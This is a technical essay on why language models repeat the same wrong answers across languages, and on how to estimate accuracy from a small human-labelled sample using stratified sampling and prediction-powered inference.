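On the Iranian exams, GPT-5's wrong answers in English and Persian matched far more often than they would by chance. The remedy depends on what causes these matches. For example, a separate translator can prevent errors caused by bad translation, but it won't help if the model never learned the fact being tested.

No published study appears to have sorted the errors a model repeats across languages by cause. Most of the evidence comes from experiments done for other purposes, and one wrong answer can have several causes.

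### One computation behind both answers

A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that represents the text at that point. If a Swahili question and its English version produce nearly the same hidden states in the middle layers, the model in effect solves one problem and words the result in two languages. An error in those layers then produces the same wrong answer in both.

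*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) traces this picture partly to a 2024 study by Wendler and colleagues, which found that LLaMA-2 models pass through English-like internal states even when the input and output are both in other languages. Tamo and colleagues used the *logit lens* to look for the same pattern in two other models. This method decodes a middle layer's hidden state as if it came from the last layer, to show which word the model favours at that point. In Qwen-3-32B, the decoded words leaned towards English through the early and middle layers and shifted to the prompt's language only near the end. Those from Bloom-7.1B did not lean towards English, but the model solved fewer than 1% of the MGSM problems, so its result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

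A shared representation can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) replaced a model's representation of a word with an average over many pairs of languages, and the output changed from "avocado" to "attorney". Some languages use one word for both, as French does with *avocat*, and the average kept only the dominant meaning. The same replacement also corrected the model's output for the French word "tour", which it had copied unchanged, to "tower".

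Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, come closest to comparing a model's hidden states for right and wrong answers. They gave the MGSM problems in 11 languages to three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and made the models reason in the language of the question. They measured how closely the hidden states in each language resembled those for the same problem in English, separating problems that a model solved in at least one of ten attempts from those it never solved.

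In German and other languages with plenty of training text, the hidden states were nearly as close to the English ones on unsolved problems as on solved ones. In Swahili, they were further from the English ones on both. In Thai, they were closer to the English ones on solved problems than on unsolved ones.

If these patterns hold more widely, a German answer is a weak check on an English one. The model seems to do much the same computation in both languages even when its answer is wrong, and writing the reasoning in German doesn't change that. A match between Swahili and English should be more informative, because the computations in those two languages differ more. The experiment doesn't test this directly. It grouped problems by whether the model solved them in the target language, so the English answer to an unsolved German problem may have been right.

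A model can make the same mistake about a fact in two languages only if it connects the question to the same internal entry in both. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. A model rarely recalled a fact correctly in two languages unless it could translate at least one of the names involved from one language to the other. They counted only matching answers that were correct, but the same reasoning should apply to matching wrong answers. A model that doesn't recognize a person's name in Korean could repeat its English mistake about that person only by chance.

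An evaluator can look for shared computation by comparing the two written solutions. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a model might multiply the seven eggs she uses, instead of the nine she sells, by $2 and answer 14. If the English and German solutions both make this mistake at the same step, the match is probably not a coincidence. Measuring hidden states would not help find such cases, since the hidden states in German look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

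### One misreading behind both answers

Some checks have the model translate the target question into English and then answer its own translation. Suppose a model translates the Swahili version of Janet's problem and leaves out the muffins. The English question now leaves 13 eggs to sell, so correct arithmetic gives $26. If the model also overlooks the muffins when it answers in Swahili, it gets $26 again, and the evaluator records a match.

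Accuracy rose when Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's own translation with the true English question, and the gain shows roughly how much such misreadings lower accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM for Bengali, Thai and Swahili, with English for comparison.

| Model | With its own translation | With the true English question | English, with the true question |
|---|---|---|---|
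| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.4% | 55.7% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.8% | 71.1% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | 59.9% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

Giving the models the true question closed more than half of the accuracy gap to English for all three. The number of wrong answers in these languages fell by 20% for Mistral, 30% for Llama and 42% for DeepSeekMath. English accuracy hardly changed, as expected if the correction improved the models' reading of the questions and not their arithmetic.

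These figures measure accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the English answer to a mistranslated question was the same wrong number as the target-language answer. But each misreading of this kind could produce such a match.

Replacing the model's own translation with one from NLLB, a dedicated translation system, raised DeepSeekMath's accuracy from 49.2% to 61.6% in Swahili but lowered it from 69.6% to 59.6% in Thai. A separate translator can still be the better choice for an agreement check even if it is slightly less accurate, because its mistakes usually make the two answers differ rather than match on the same wrong answer.

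Larger models also misread questions in languages they know poorly. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) sorted the errors of two models on a variant of MGSM. It found that DeepSeek V3's rate of language misunderstandings was below 10% in every high-resource language but 62% in Twi, a language of Ghana. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower rates but the same trend. The misunderstandings often carried over into the reasoning and led to a wrong final answer.

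A solution that is correct for a slightly different problem suggests this cause. The evaluator can confirm it by having a speaker of the language or a separate system retranslate the question, then giving the model the new English version. If the English answer changes from 26 to 18 while the Swahili answer stays at 26, the original answers matched because of the translation.

### The same guess where knowledge is missing

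A model that hasn't learned a fact, or can't retrieve it in the language it is using, often answers with something typical. Diskind and colleagues asked in Italian where Rubén Saúl Stiglitz, an Argentine lawyer, earned his law degree. When the model had to work through English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, the most obvious guess for an Argentine. It chose Spanish when allowed to pick the language, and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

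In another example, they asked in Portuguese what goes into a drink called Gloriao besides burnt sugar, boiled water and the spirit aguardente. The model answered lemon zest when it worked through English, but correctly answered coffee when it worked in Portuguese.

Both examples show a default guess. Diskind and colleagues chose them to show English failing where another language succeeded, so they aren't measured cases of two languages sharing an error. But the same guess would be just as plausible in Japanese or Hindi. If the model can retrieve the lawyer's university only in Spanish, an evaluator who compares Japanese with English may well get the same wrong answer, Buenos Aires, in both.

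The examples come from ECLeKTic, a test of facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages. One would expect the right answer to be in the minority for such facts. When the model worked through each question in a fixed set of languages, at least one attempt was right for 79.3% of the questions, but a majority vote was right for only 53.4%. Some of that difference is luck, since more attempts give more chances to hit the right answer. The rest comes from questions that the model could answer correctly in some language, but where more of its attempts gave the same wrong answer or the attempts were too scattered for the right answer to win.

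Asking the question again in the same language will not reliably expose a default guess. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude model on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When both models chose the same wrong option, each tended to choose it consistently across repeated attempts. The sample is small and the paper presents the result as exploratory, but it is a reason not to assume that a stable answer reflects knowledge.

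A better test is to ask about similar people or things. If the model says that several little-known Argentine lawyers studied at the University of Buenos Aires, its answer about Stiglitz is probably a guess as well. The evaluator can also add the language of the place the fact comes from as a second pivot. If the English and Japanese answers to a question about Argentina agree but the Spanish answer differs, the evaluator should not automatically accept the majority answer.

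### Few options, fixed habits and common slips

On a multiple-choice test, some wrong answers match across languages only because there are few options, and more match if the model tends to choose the same letter. The evaluator can check for this tendency by rotating the options, so that the text under B moves to C, and asking again in both languages. A model that chose B the first time is following the letter if it chooses B again, but if it switches to C, it is choosing by content, and a matching wrong answer in the other language reflects a mistake about the question itself.

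Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, applied such rotations to 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain letters, which persisted when the options moved to different letters. But this pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Without that model, only a small effect remained, so letter preferences are probably a minor cause of shared errors in large models.

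Ali also found that when a single model's answers were drawn independently, they showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together across questions. Such a tendency appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples. The experiment compared answers across questions, not languages, but using a different seed for each language is an easy precaution.

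If rotating the options is impractical, an evaluator can use a statistical baseline instead, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* does to compare models. The evaluator collects the questions that the model got wrong in both languages, shuffles the wrong letters among those questions separately for each language, and counts the matches. Repeating this many times shows how many matches the letter preferences alone would produce. This baseline is fairer than assuming a one-in-three chance of a match, but it requires gold labels to identify the wrong answers.

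For yes/no questions, the corresponding habit is to say yes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a test that needs no labels. It pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The paper compares different models, but an evaluator could use the same test on one model in two languages.

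The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers contain no contradiction. Even after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, and the rest looked the same as agreement on the truth.

A model that tends to skip a step could skip the same one in any language and reach the same wrong number. In Janet's problem, forgetting the muffins gives $26, forgetting breakfast gives $24, and stopping before the price gives 9. In *MGSM-Pro*, the rates of arithmetic errors for DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed roughly level across languages, while misunderstandings rose steeply. This is weak evidence that such slips depend on the problem rather than the language, because a model can have the same error rate in two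 languages but make its errors on different problems.

To check for a skipped step, the evaluator can try to reproduce the wrong number by leaving out one step of the solution at a time. If the model answers 26 in both languages, and leaving out the muffins gives 26, the skipped step is enough to explain the match.

### Faulty questions and memorized answers

Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong in both languages because the original question or the answer key is faulty. Such a fault affects every language, whereas a translation error, such as the German "each additional glass" in MGSM that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* describes, affects one language and so tends to cause disagreement. The quilt problem, for example, has two defensible answers, 44 and 48 blocks. If the key lists 44 and a model answers 48 in both English and Swahili, the evaluator records a shared error, even though 48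 follows from a reasonable reading of the question.

Flawed items become more noticeable as models improve, because they remain when the ordinary mistakes have gone. The best way to find them is to look for questions that several unrelated models get "wrong" with the same answer. All four models tested in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* got the same six of the 46 GPQA questions wrong, and the paper lists flawed items among the possible reasons. A subject expert should read such questions before anyone counts them against the model.

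A model can also repeat an answer it has memorized. Many benchmark questions are on the internet, so a model may have seen them with an answer during training. If it recognizes the question in two languages, it can recall the same answer in both without solving anything. When the memorized answer is wrong, or belongs to a slightly different version of the question, the model gives the same wrong answer in both languages.

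Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested for memorized answers by changing one number in each problem, so that the old answer should be wrong. They used only MGSM problems that the model had solved without writing any reasoning, since those answers are the most likely to come from memory. The table shows how often the model still gave the old answer over ten attempts per problem.

| Model and condition | English | German | Japanese | Swahili |
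|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no written reasoning | 31% | 40% | 51% | 52% |
| 7B, with reasoning | 25% | 27% | 32% | 19% |
| 32B, no written reasoning | 32% | 31% | 47% | 37% |
| 32B, with reasoning | 20% | 18% | 26% | 22% |

These percentages are upper limits on memorization, because the old answer was still correct for about 10% of the edited problems. The models also did fairly well on problems reworded without changing the numbers. Without written reasoning, the 32B model solved 81% of these in English and 83% in Swahili, which would be unlikely if it recognized only the original wording. Memory therefore seems to explain some answers but not most. The paper does not report whether the models gave the old answer to the same problems in different languages, which an evaluator would need to know to interpret agreement.

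The same edit can check a single match. If Janet's ducks lay 17 eggs instead of 16, she makes $20. A model that still answers $18 in both languages may be recalling the answer to the original question. This is less likely when the model writes out its reasoning, as the table shows, and questions written after the model's training data were collected avoid this recall.

### Questions whose answer depends on the place

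The causes so far apply to questions that have the same right answer in every language, but many ordinary questions have a right answer that depends on the language they are asked in. One model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, replied that the United States Constitution was signed on September 17, 1787. The same reply would be reasonable in English, so the two answers would match, but the French one is wrong for nearly anyone who would ask in French.

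Questions whose right answer differs between languages are a more serious problem for the check than ordinary shared errors. If a question has only one right answer, a target answer that matches a right pivot answer is also right. For these questions, a target answer can be wrong even when it matches a right pivot answer, so a perfect pivot doesn't solve the problem. Two answers can also differ and both be right, as with the start of the tax year.

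The example comes from *Location Not Found* by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026). They wrote 44 questions about topics such as emergency numbers, legal ages and first presidents, had annotators translate them into 12 languages, and collected the right answers for 49 countries and regions. They then asked 32 models the questions without naming a place. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

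In languages other than English, the models gave the answer that is right for the United States in 50% of their replies. They should have given it in about 26%, since some countries share that answer. Indonesia and the United States, for instance, both have a drinking age of 21. The excess ranged from almost nothing for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

Most of these replies would not count as shared errors. In 17.5% of all replies, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one, so a program that extracts a single answer could pick either. In 8.7%, it preferred an answer that is correct both in the United States and somewhere the language is spoken. For example, when asked for the emergency number in Spanish, it gave 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one, as with the French constitution.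 These last replies pose the clearest danger to a check with an English pivot.

More accurate models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the place named in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that scored above 70%, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes (a correlation of 0.64). An English pivot that answers for the United States would give those same wrong answers.

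Models that answer from documents instead of memory can give different answers in different languages. Ki and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. The researchers chose facts from after each model's training, so that the model had to rely on the articles. In one experiment, they put a false version of a fact into the English article so that it contradicted the other one. The models mostly followed the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English.

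That causes mismatches, not shared errors. The other experiment, in which only the non-English article contained the fact, is more relevant to false agreement. The closed models, such as GPT-5.5, generally found the fact whichever language the question was in. The facts in that experiment were true, but a false statement that appears in only one document would presumably reach both answers in the same way, and the evaluator would see a match. For a system that searches the web, it is therefore worth recording which documents each answer relied on, because two answers based on the same page don't independently confirm what it says.

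Whether the answer to a medical question depends on place is often unclear. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* compares guidelines for osteoporosis. American doctors combine bone density with a risk tool that uses about 10 variables, while doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, age and gender. How a drug works, by contrast, is the same everywhere. The paper found no medical benchmark that separates the two kinds of question, so we don't know how many of the mismatches between languages in earlier medical studies were errors.

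Language is also a poor guide to where someone is. A question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid or a patient in Buenos Aires. Resck and colleagues argue that once a model has been told who the user is, it should give that user the same answer in every language, and they treat a change of answer as a failure to follow instructions. If both versions of a question name the place, the question has one right answer, and agreement can again count as evidence that the model's answer is correct. An agreement check should therefore use "What is the emergency number in Spain?" rather than "What is the emergency number?"

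An evaluator can find many of these questions by considering whether a traveller would need to ask them again after crossing a border. A quick test for the others is to add a country to the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Separate models share mistakes too

A model uses the same weights in both languages, which may explain why it repeats its mistakes, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm and 349 on another run by Hugging Face. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Matches were less common with more options, but they exceeded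 chance by about the same number of percentage points.

More accurate models had more errors in common. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, choose the same wrong option on about 74% of the questions they both miss, compared with about 52% for two models one standard deviation below average. On the Hugging Face data, accuracy made less difference, and a shared base architecture raised this rate by about eight percentage points.

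This trend has at least two possible explanations. Better models may learn the same misconceptions from similar training text. Or, as models improve, a larger share of the questions they still miss may have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, so that any competent respondent would choose the same answer. The regression cannot separate the two explanations, and both would also apply when one model answers in two languages.

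Other comparisons also find strongly related errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Part of this correlation must come from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

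Kim and colleagues also used strong models' answers as a substitute answer key, much as an evaluator uses English answers to judge Swahili ones. Each strong model's key overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models, which lost credit for questions that only they got right. Models are usually weaker in Swahili than in English, so judging Swahili answers against English ones would probably overestimate their accuracy.

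Choosing a more different partner may help less than choosing a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues show why with a formula for claims that are either true or false. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap added by the correlation. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims in each of two languages, and the correlation is 0.36. It then accepts 9.8% of false claims in both languages. Replacing one language with another that has the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26 would reduce this to 8.2%. Keeping the original correlation and halving both error rates would reduce it to 4.2%.

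Their measurements on 15 open models show a similarly small benefit from diversity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods use simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their hidden states, so the figures for written answers could differ.

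One model's answers in two languages may share even more errors than two models' answers do, since they come from the same weights and training text as well as the same questions. The Iranian exam results are consistent with this but don't establish it. When both answers were wrong, they were the same for 82% of questions with GPT-5, 75% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% with Grok 4 and 61% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two most accurate models had the highest rates, as the trend between models would suggest. However, the results cover only four models on one exam, and the 60% average between separate models on Helm comes from different questions and mostly older models.

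A direct test would put the same labelled questions to several models in two languages. If one model's English and Swahili answers share more errors than two models' English answers do, the shared weights are probably responsible. If the rates are similar, the questions and the training text the models have in common explain most of the overlap, and a second model would be no better a check than a second language. Repeating the test on successive versions of one model would show whether its answers in the two languages share a larger proportion of their errors as it improves.

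## Testing the proxy with a small labelled sample

An evaluator needs gold labels to estimate how many of the matching answers in a whole test are wrong, because tracing a few matches to a cause does not show this. For one model in one language, 200 labels can be enough. The evaluator splits the questions by whether the model's answers in the two languages agree, has people mark a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size.

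### Drawing and marking the sample

1. Run the agreement check on every question and sort the pairs into matching and differing answers. A target reply with no readable answer counts as wrong and needs no marking. If only the pivot answer is missing, the pair goes with the differing answers.
2. Decide how many answers to mark in each group, then pick them with a random number generator. The first 100 rows are a poor substitute, because many tests are sorted by topic or difficulty.
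3. Mix the two groups together and give them to people who speak the target language and can answer the questions themselves. Show them the question and the model's whole reply in that language, but not the pivot answer or whether the two matched.
4. Calculate the share of right answers in each group. Among the matching answers, this share is the precision of agreement.
5. Multiply each share by its group's proportion of all the questions and add the results to get the target-language accuracy.

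People can mark final answers consistently, at least in arithmetic. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of 11 languages judged 179 solutions to word problems. They agreed with an automated marker, Claude Sonnet 5, about whether the final answer was right on 97.8% of the items. All four disagreements involved truncated text, so markers should see the whole reply. However, these speakers were given the correct answer. Markers in an audit without an answer key must first solve the problem, so a second person should mark part of the sample again.

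Markers will find some answers hard to judge. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns against discarding ambiguous results when evaluating a diagnostic test. One option in its guidance is to do the calculation twice, counting the ambiguous results differently each time. The same method works here, with unclear answers counted first as correct and then as wrong. If 77% of answers match and markers are unsure about five of the 100 matching answers they see, the two estimates of accuracy will differ by almost four percentage points.

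### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in Swahili and English, and 770 of the answers match. Speakers mark 100 matching Swahili answers and find 90 right. They also mark 100 of the Swahili answers that differ from the English ones and find 30 right. The estimated Swahili accuracy is

0.77 × 0.90 + 0.23 × 0.30 = 0.762, or 76.2%.

The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.77² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.23² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.050,

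or about five points either way. If the speakers had marked 200 answers drawn at random from the whole test, the margin would be about six points, and they would need about 280 to get it down to five.

This formula treats the agreement rate of 77% as exact. If the 1,000 questions are a sample of what people will ask in future, the margin is slightly larger, at 5.2 points. If they are the only questions of interest, the margin is 4.5 points, because we already know which of the 200 marked answers are correct.

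Raw agreement is 77%, very close to the estimated accuracy here. But suppose the speakers had found only 60 of the 100 matching answers right.

| | 90 of 100 matching answers right | 60 of 100 matching answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77% | 77% |
| Estimated shared errors in 1,000 questions | 77 | 308 |
| Estimated rescues in 1,000 questions | 69 | 69 |
| **Estimated accuracy** | **76.2%** | **53.1%** |
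| Raw agreement is too high by | 0.8 points | 23.9 points |

Shared errors and rescues nearly cancel out in the first case but not in the second, where agreement is 24 points too high.

A much smaller sample can reveal an error of that size. World A and World B, the two imaginary tests described earlier, have the same agreement rate. But a speaker who checked 20 matching answers from each would expect to find about 19 correct in World A and 11 in World B.

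The formula for the margin doesn't work when the markers find no errors. If all 100 sampled matching answers are right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the other 670 could contain mistakes. A common rule is that with no errors among *n* answers, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*, which is 3% here.

### Why the matching answers need marking

Answers that match across languages can still be wrong, but evaluators tend to check only the ones that differ, because a disagreement proves that there is an error and a match seems to need no checking. In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an existing one, uses a better test to settle the cases where they disagree, and assumes that the rest are correct. The FDA advises against discrepant resolution because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

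In the example, this method would count all 770 matching answers as right and add the 69 rescues, giving an estimated accuracy of 83.9%. It would give the same figure whether 90% or 60% of the matching answers were right. The estimate is too high by the share of all answers that match but are wrong, however many disagreements the evaluator resolves.

According to the FDA's guidance, there is no known valid way to measure a test's performance by checking only the cases where two tests disagree, even with a perfect reference. At least some of the cases where they agree need checking too. The guidance also says that repeating either original test provides no useful information about performance. Similarly, asking a language model the Swahili or English question again is no substitute for marking its answer.

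Marking only a handful of matching answers because they look safe is a milder form of the same mistake. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the harm on 19 question-answering systems, using human judgments of whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They grouped each system's answers by an automatic score, then compared distributing 250 human labels in proportion to group size with giving fewer labels to groups where the automatic scores implied little uncertainty.

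The second method reduced the mean squared error by up to 49.5% for some systems but increased it by up to 71.7% for others. In the worst case, the group with the highest scores received five labels instead of 25, although people accepted only 77% of its answers.

Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. In the Swahili example, that means marking 154 matching and 46 differing answers, which reduces the margin from 5.0 points to 4.8. The best split, 137 and 63, would reduce it only to 4.7, and nobody could know that split in advance. An equal split loses little accuracy and provides more information about the disagreements.

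Choosing each group's sample size before marking begins avoids confidence intervals that miss the true value too often. When the researchers instead marked a few answers first, used them to decide which group needed more, and averaged all the labels in each group, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of trials, depending on the system.

### Prediction-powered inference

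The correction in the worked example is an instance of *prediction-powered inference*, a general method that combines many predictions with a few trusted measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientific data such as protein structures, where machine-learning predictions cost far less than laboratory tests. In an agreement check, the prediction is that a target answer is right if it matches the pivot answer.

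Let *f* be 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ, and let *Y* be 1 if the target answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is

accuracy = (average of *f* over the unmarked questions) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the marked questions).

The first average is the agreement rate. The second, which the paper calls the rectifier, corrects it. A shared error adds 1 to the sum of *f* − *Y*, a rescue subtracts 1, and every other case adds nothing. The rectifier is therefore the rate of shared errors minus the rate of rescues, which is the difference between agreement and target accuracy derived earlier.

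The method doesn't require errors in the two languages to be independent, unlike the estimates from three languages without labels, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model makes mistakes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with an invented student testing whether instructions to write plainly improve a model's output. The student's automatic judge favours long answers, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the instructions appear not to help. After the student marks 15 randomly chosen answers from each version, the corrected estimate gives a different result, although the student never discovers the bias. The method does require accurate labels and a random choice of which answers to mark.

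For yes/no judgments such as these, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes out the uncertainty. If *A* is the agreement rate, *S* the share of shared errors and *R* the share of rescues, with *n* marked and *N* unmarked questions, the variance of the estimate is

*A*(1 − *A*)/*N* + (*S* + *R* − (*S* − *R*)²)/*n*.

In the Swahili example, with 200 questions marked at random and 800 unmarked, the basic method gives a margin of 6.0 points, slightly worse than the 5.9 points from using the marks alone. The method is inefficient here because it predicts that every differing answer is wrong, when 30% of them are right.

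Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the predictions a weight, *λ*. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. The data determine the weight, so that with enough labels the result should be no worse than using the labels alone. In a slightly simplified form, which compares the marked questions with the whole test,

accuracy = accuracy on marked questions + *λ* × (agreement on all questions − agreement on marked questions).

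For a yes/no check, the best weight in this form is the difference between the shares of right answers in the two groups. Suppose a random sample of 200 includes 150 matching answers, 135 of them right, and 50 differing answers, 15 of them right. The weight is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Accuracy and agreement in the sample are both 75%, but agreement on the whole test is 77%. The sample contains slightly too few matching answers, so the estimate rises by 0.60 × 2 points to 76.2%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the whole test gives the same result. The adjustment reduces the margin of error to about five points.

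An evaluator who has only matches and mismatches can therefore use the simpler calculation. The general method is useful when agreement is a matter of degree. For example, *f* could be the share of five English answers that match the Swahili one, or the overlap between the claims in two long answers.

### Separate results for each language, model and difficulty level

A single precision estimate for a whole test can hide differences between easy and hard questions, so each difficulty level needs its own estimate. The table splits the worked example into 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones.

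| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 |
| Matching answers | 540 (90%) | 230 (58%) |
| Right among marked matching answers | 68 of 70 (97%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Right among marked differing answers | 12 of 26 (46%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| **Estimated accuracy** | **92%** | **53%** |
| Margin of error | 4 points | 10 points |

The levels should come from something fixed before the model answers, such as the school year or the number of steps in a solution.

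The margin for hard questions is wide because only 104 of the marked answers are at that level. An evaluator who needs a more precise figure should draw a larger sample of them. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, extend the general method to groups of questions like these and allow each group its own weight. They expect the largest gains when the automatic check is more reliable for some kinds of question than for others. For instance, a program may judge answers about the capital of France more reliably than answers about the best way to cook a hamburger.

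Using too many groups can increase the error. In one comparison by Liu, Zou and colleagues, dividing 100 labels among 40 groups left 30 of the groups with only two labels each, and using half as many score bands gave a smaller error.

A labelled sample from one language can't correct the results for another. Standard prediction-powered inference assumes that the marked and unmarked questions come from the same population, and Swahili and Hausa answers do not. Suppose 60% of a model's Hausa answers match its English ones. An evaluator who assumed that 90% of the matching answers and 30% of the differing ones are right, as in Swahili, would estimate Hausa accuracy at 66%. If the true Hausa rates are 70% and 20%, accuracy is 50%. Two languages can easily differ this much, because the causes of shared errors, such as misread questions, vary with how well the model knows the language.

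A new version of the model needs a new sample for the same reason. An update could correct most of the errors that differ between languages and leave the shared ones. Accuracy would rise, but a match between languages could become weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If each version's accuracy has a margin of error of five points and the samples are independent, the difference has a margin of about seven, so an improvement from 76% to 80% could be chance. Marking the same questions for both versions usually narrows the margin, because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other.

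More precise estimates for individual systems don't guarantee a better ranking. In the study by Liu, Zou and colleagues, giving fewer labels to groups with confident scores reduced the estimation error for 13 of the 19 systems. But this method identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

Marking 200 answers in each of ten languages means 2,000 judgments. Where that is too expensive, marking 30 matching answers per language will still reveal a serious failure. If 27 of the 30 are right, the precision of agreement is unlikely to be as low as 60%.

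### Right answers with unsound reasoning

Marking only final answers leaves the reasoning unchecked. In the problem about Janet's ducks, a model can get the correct answer, 18, by adding the price of an egg to the number of eggs (16 + 2). If it does this in both English and Swahili, its answers agree and are correct, but the same method would fail on almost any other problem.

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, studied how often a model's reasoning fails to support its answer. They gave six open Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history and politics, in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. They translated the replies into English and removed the final answers. They then used a separate run of Llama-4-Scout, one of the six models, to judge which option the remaining reasoning supported. They counted a mismatch when this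 differed from the option the original model had chosen.

They summarize the result as a fall in accuracy from 80% in high-resource languages to 70% in low-resource ones, while mismatches between reasoning and answer more than doubled. Their averages for each model show smaller changes. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.7 points lower in Ukrainian and Korean, which they class as lower-resource, than in the other four languages. The mismatch rate rose from 2–5% to 5–8%, which made it 1.3 to 2.3 times as high, depending on the model. The mismatch rate therefore changed much more, in proportion, than accuracy did.

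Most of that increase comes from Korean. When the final answer was right, the reasoning failed to support it in 6% to 9% of Korean replies, but in less than 3% of replies in any other language. The translation into English may be partly responsible. A native speaker checked 30 translated Spanish replies and found errors in two, but the paper reports no similar check for Korean.

The automated judge is another weakness. Two people agreed on which option the reasoning supported in 24 replies, and the judge chose the same option in only 15 of them. A judge that makes this many errors cannot reliably measure a mismatch rate of a few percent. The study provides stronger evidence that right answers can come with unsupported reasoning than it does about how often this happens in each language.

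Mismatches were more common when the final answer was wrong, at 3% to 13% in English and 18% to 28% in Korean. Even an evaluator without gold labels could therefore use a mismatch as a reason to check an answer.

Classifying reasoning errors is harder than spotting a wrong answer. Beesetty tried to count how often 12 models, tested in 11 languages, identify a necessary part of a problem and then drop or misuse it. For example, a model might mention Janet's muffins but not subtract the eggs used to make them. Claude Sonnet 5 marked each solution and quoted evidence for each kind of error it found.

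Half of the failed solutions showed evidence of more than one kind of failure, so the program that gave each solution a single label had to check for the kinds in some order. Changing that order moved the share of failures labelled as dropped parts from 26% to 76%. A finding that dropped parts were the most common failure would therefore mainly reflect which label the program checked first.

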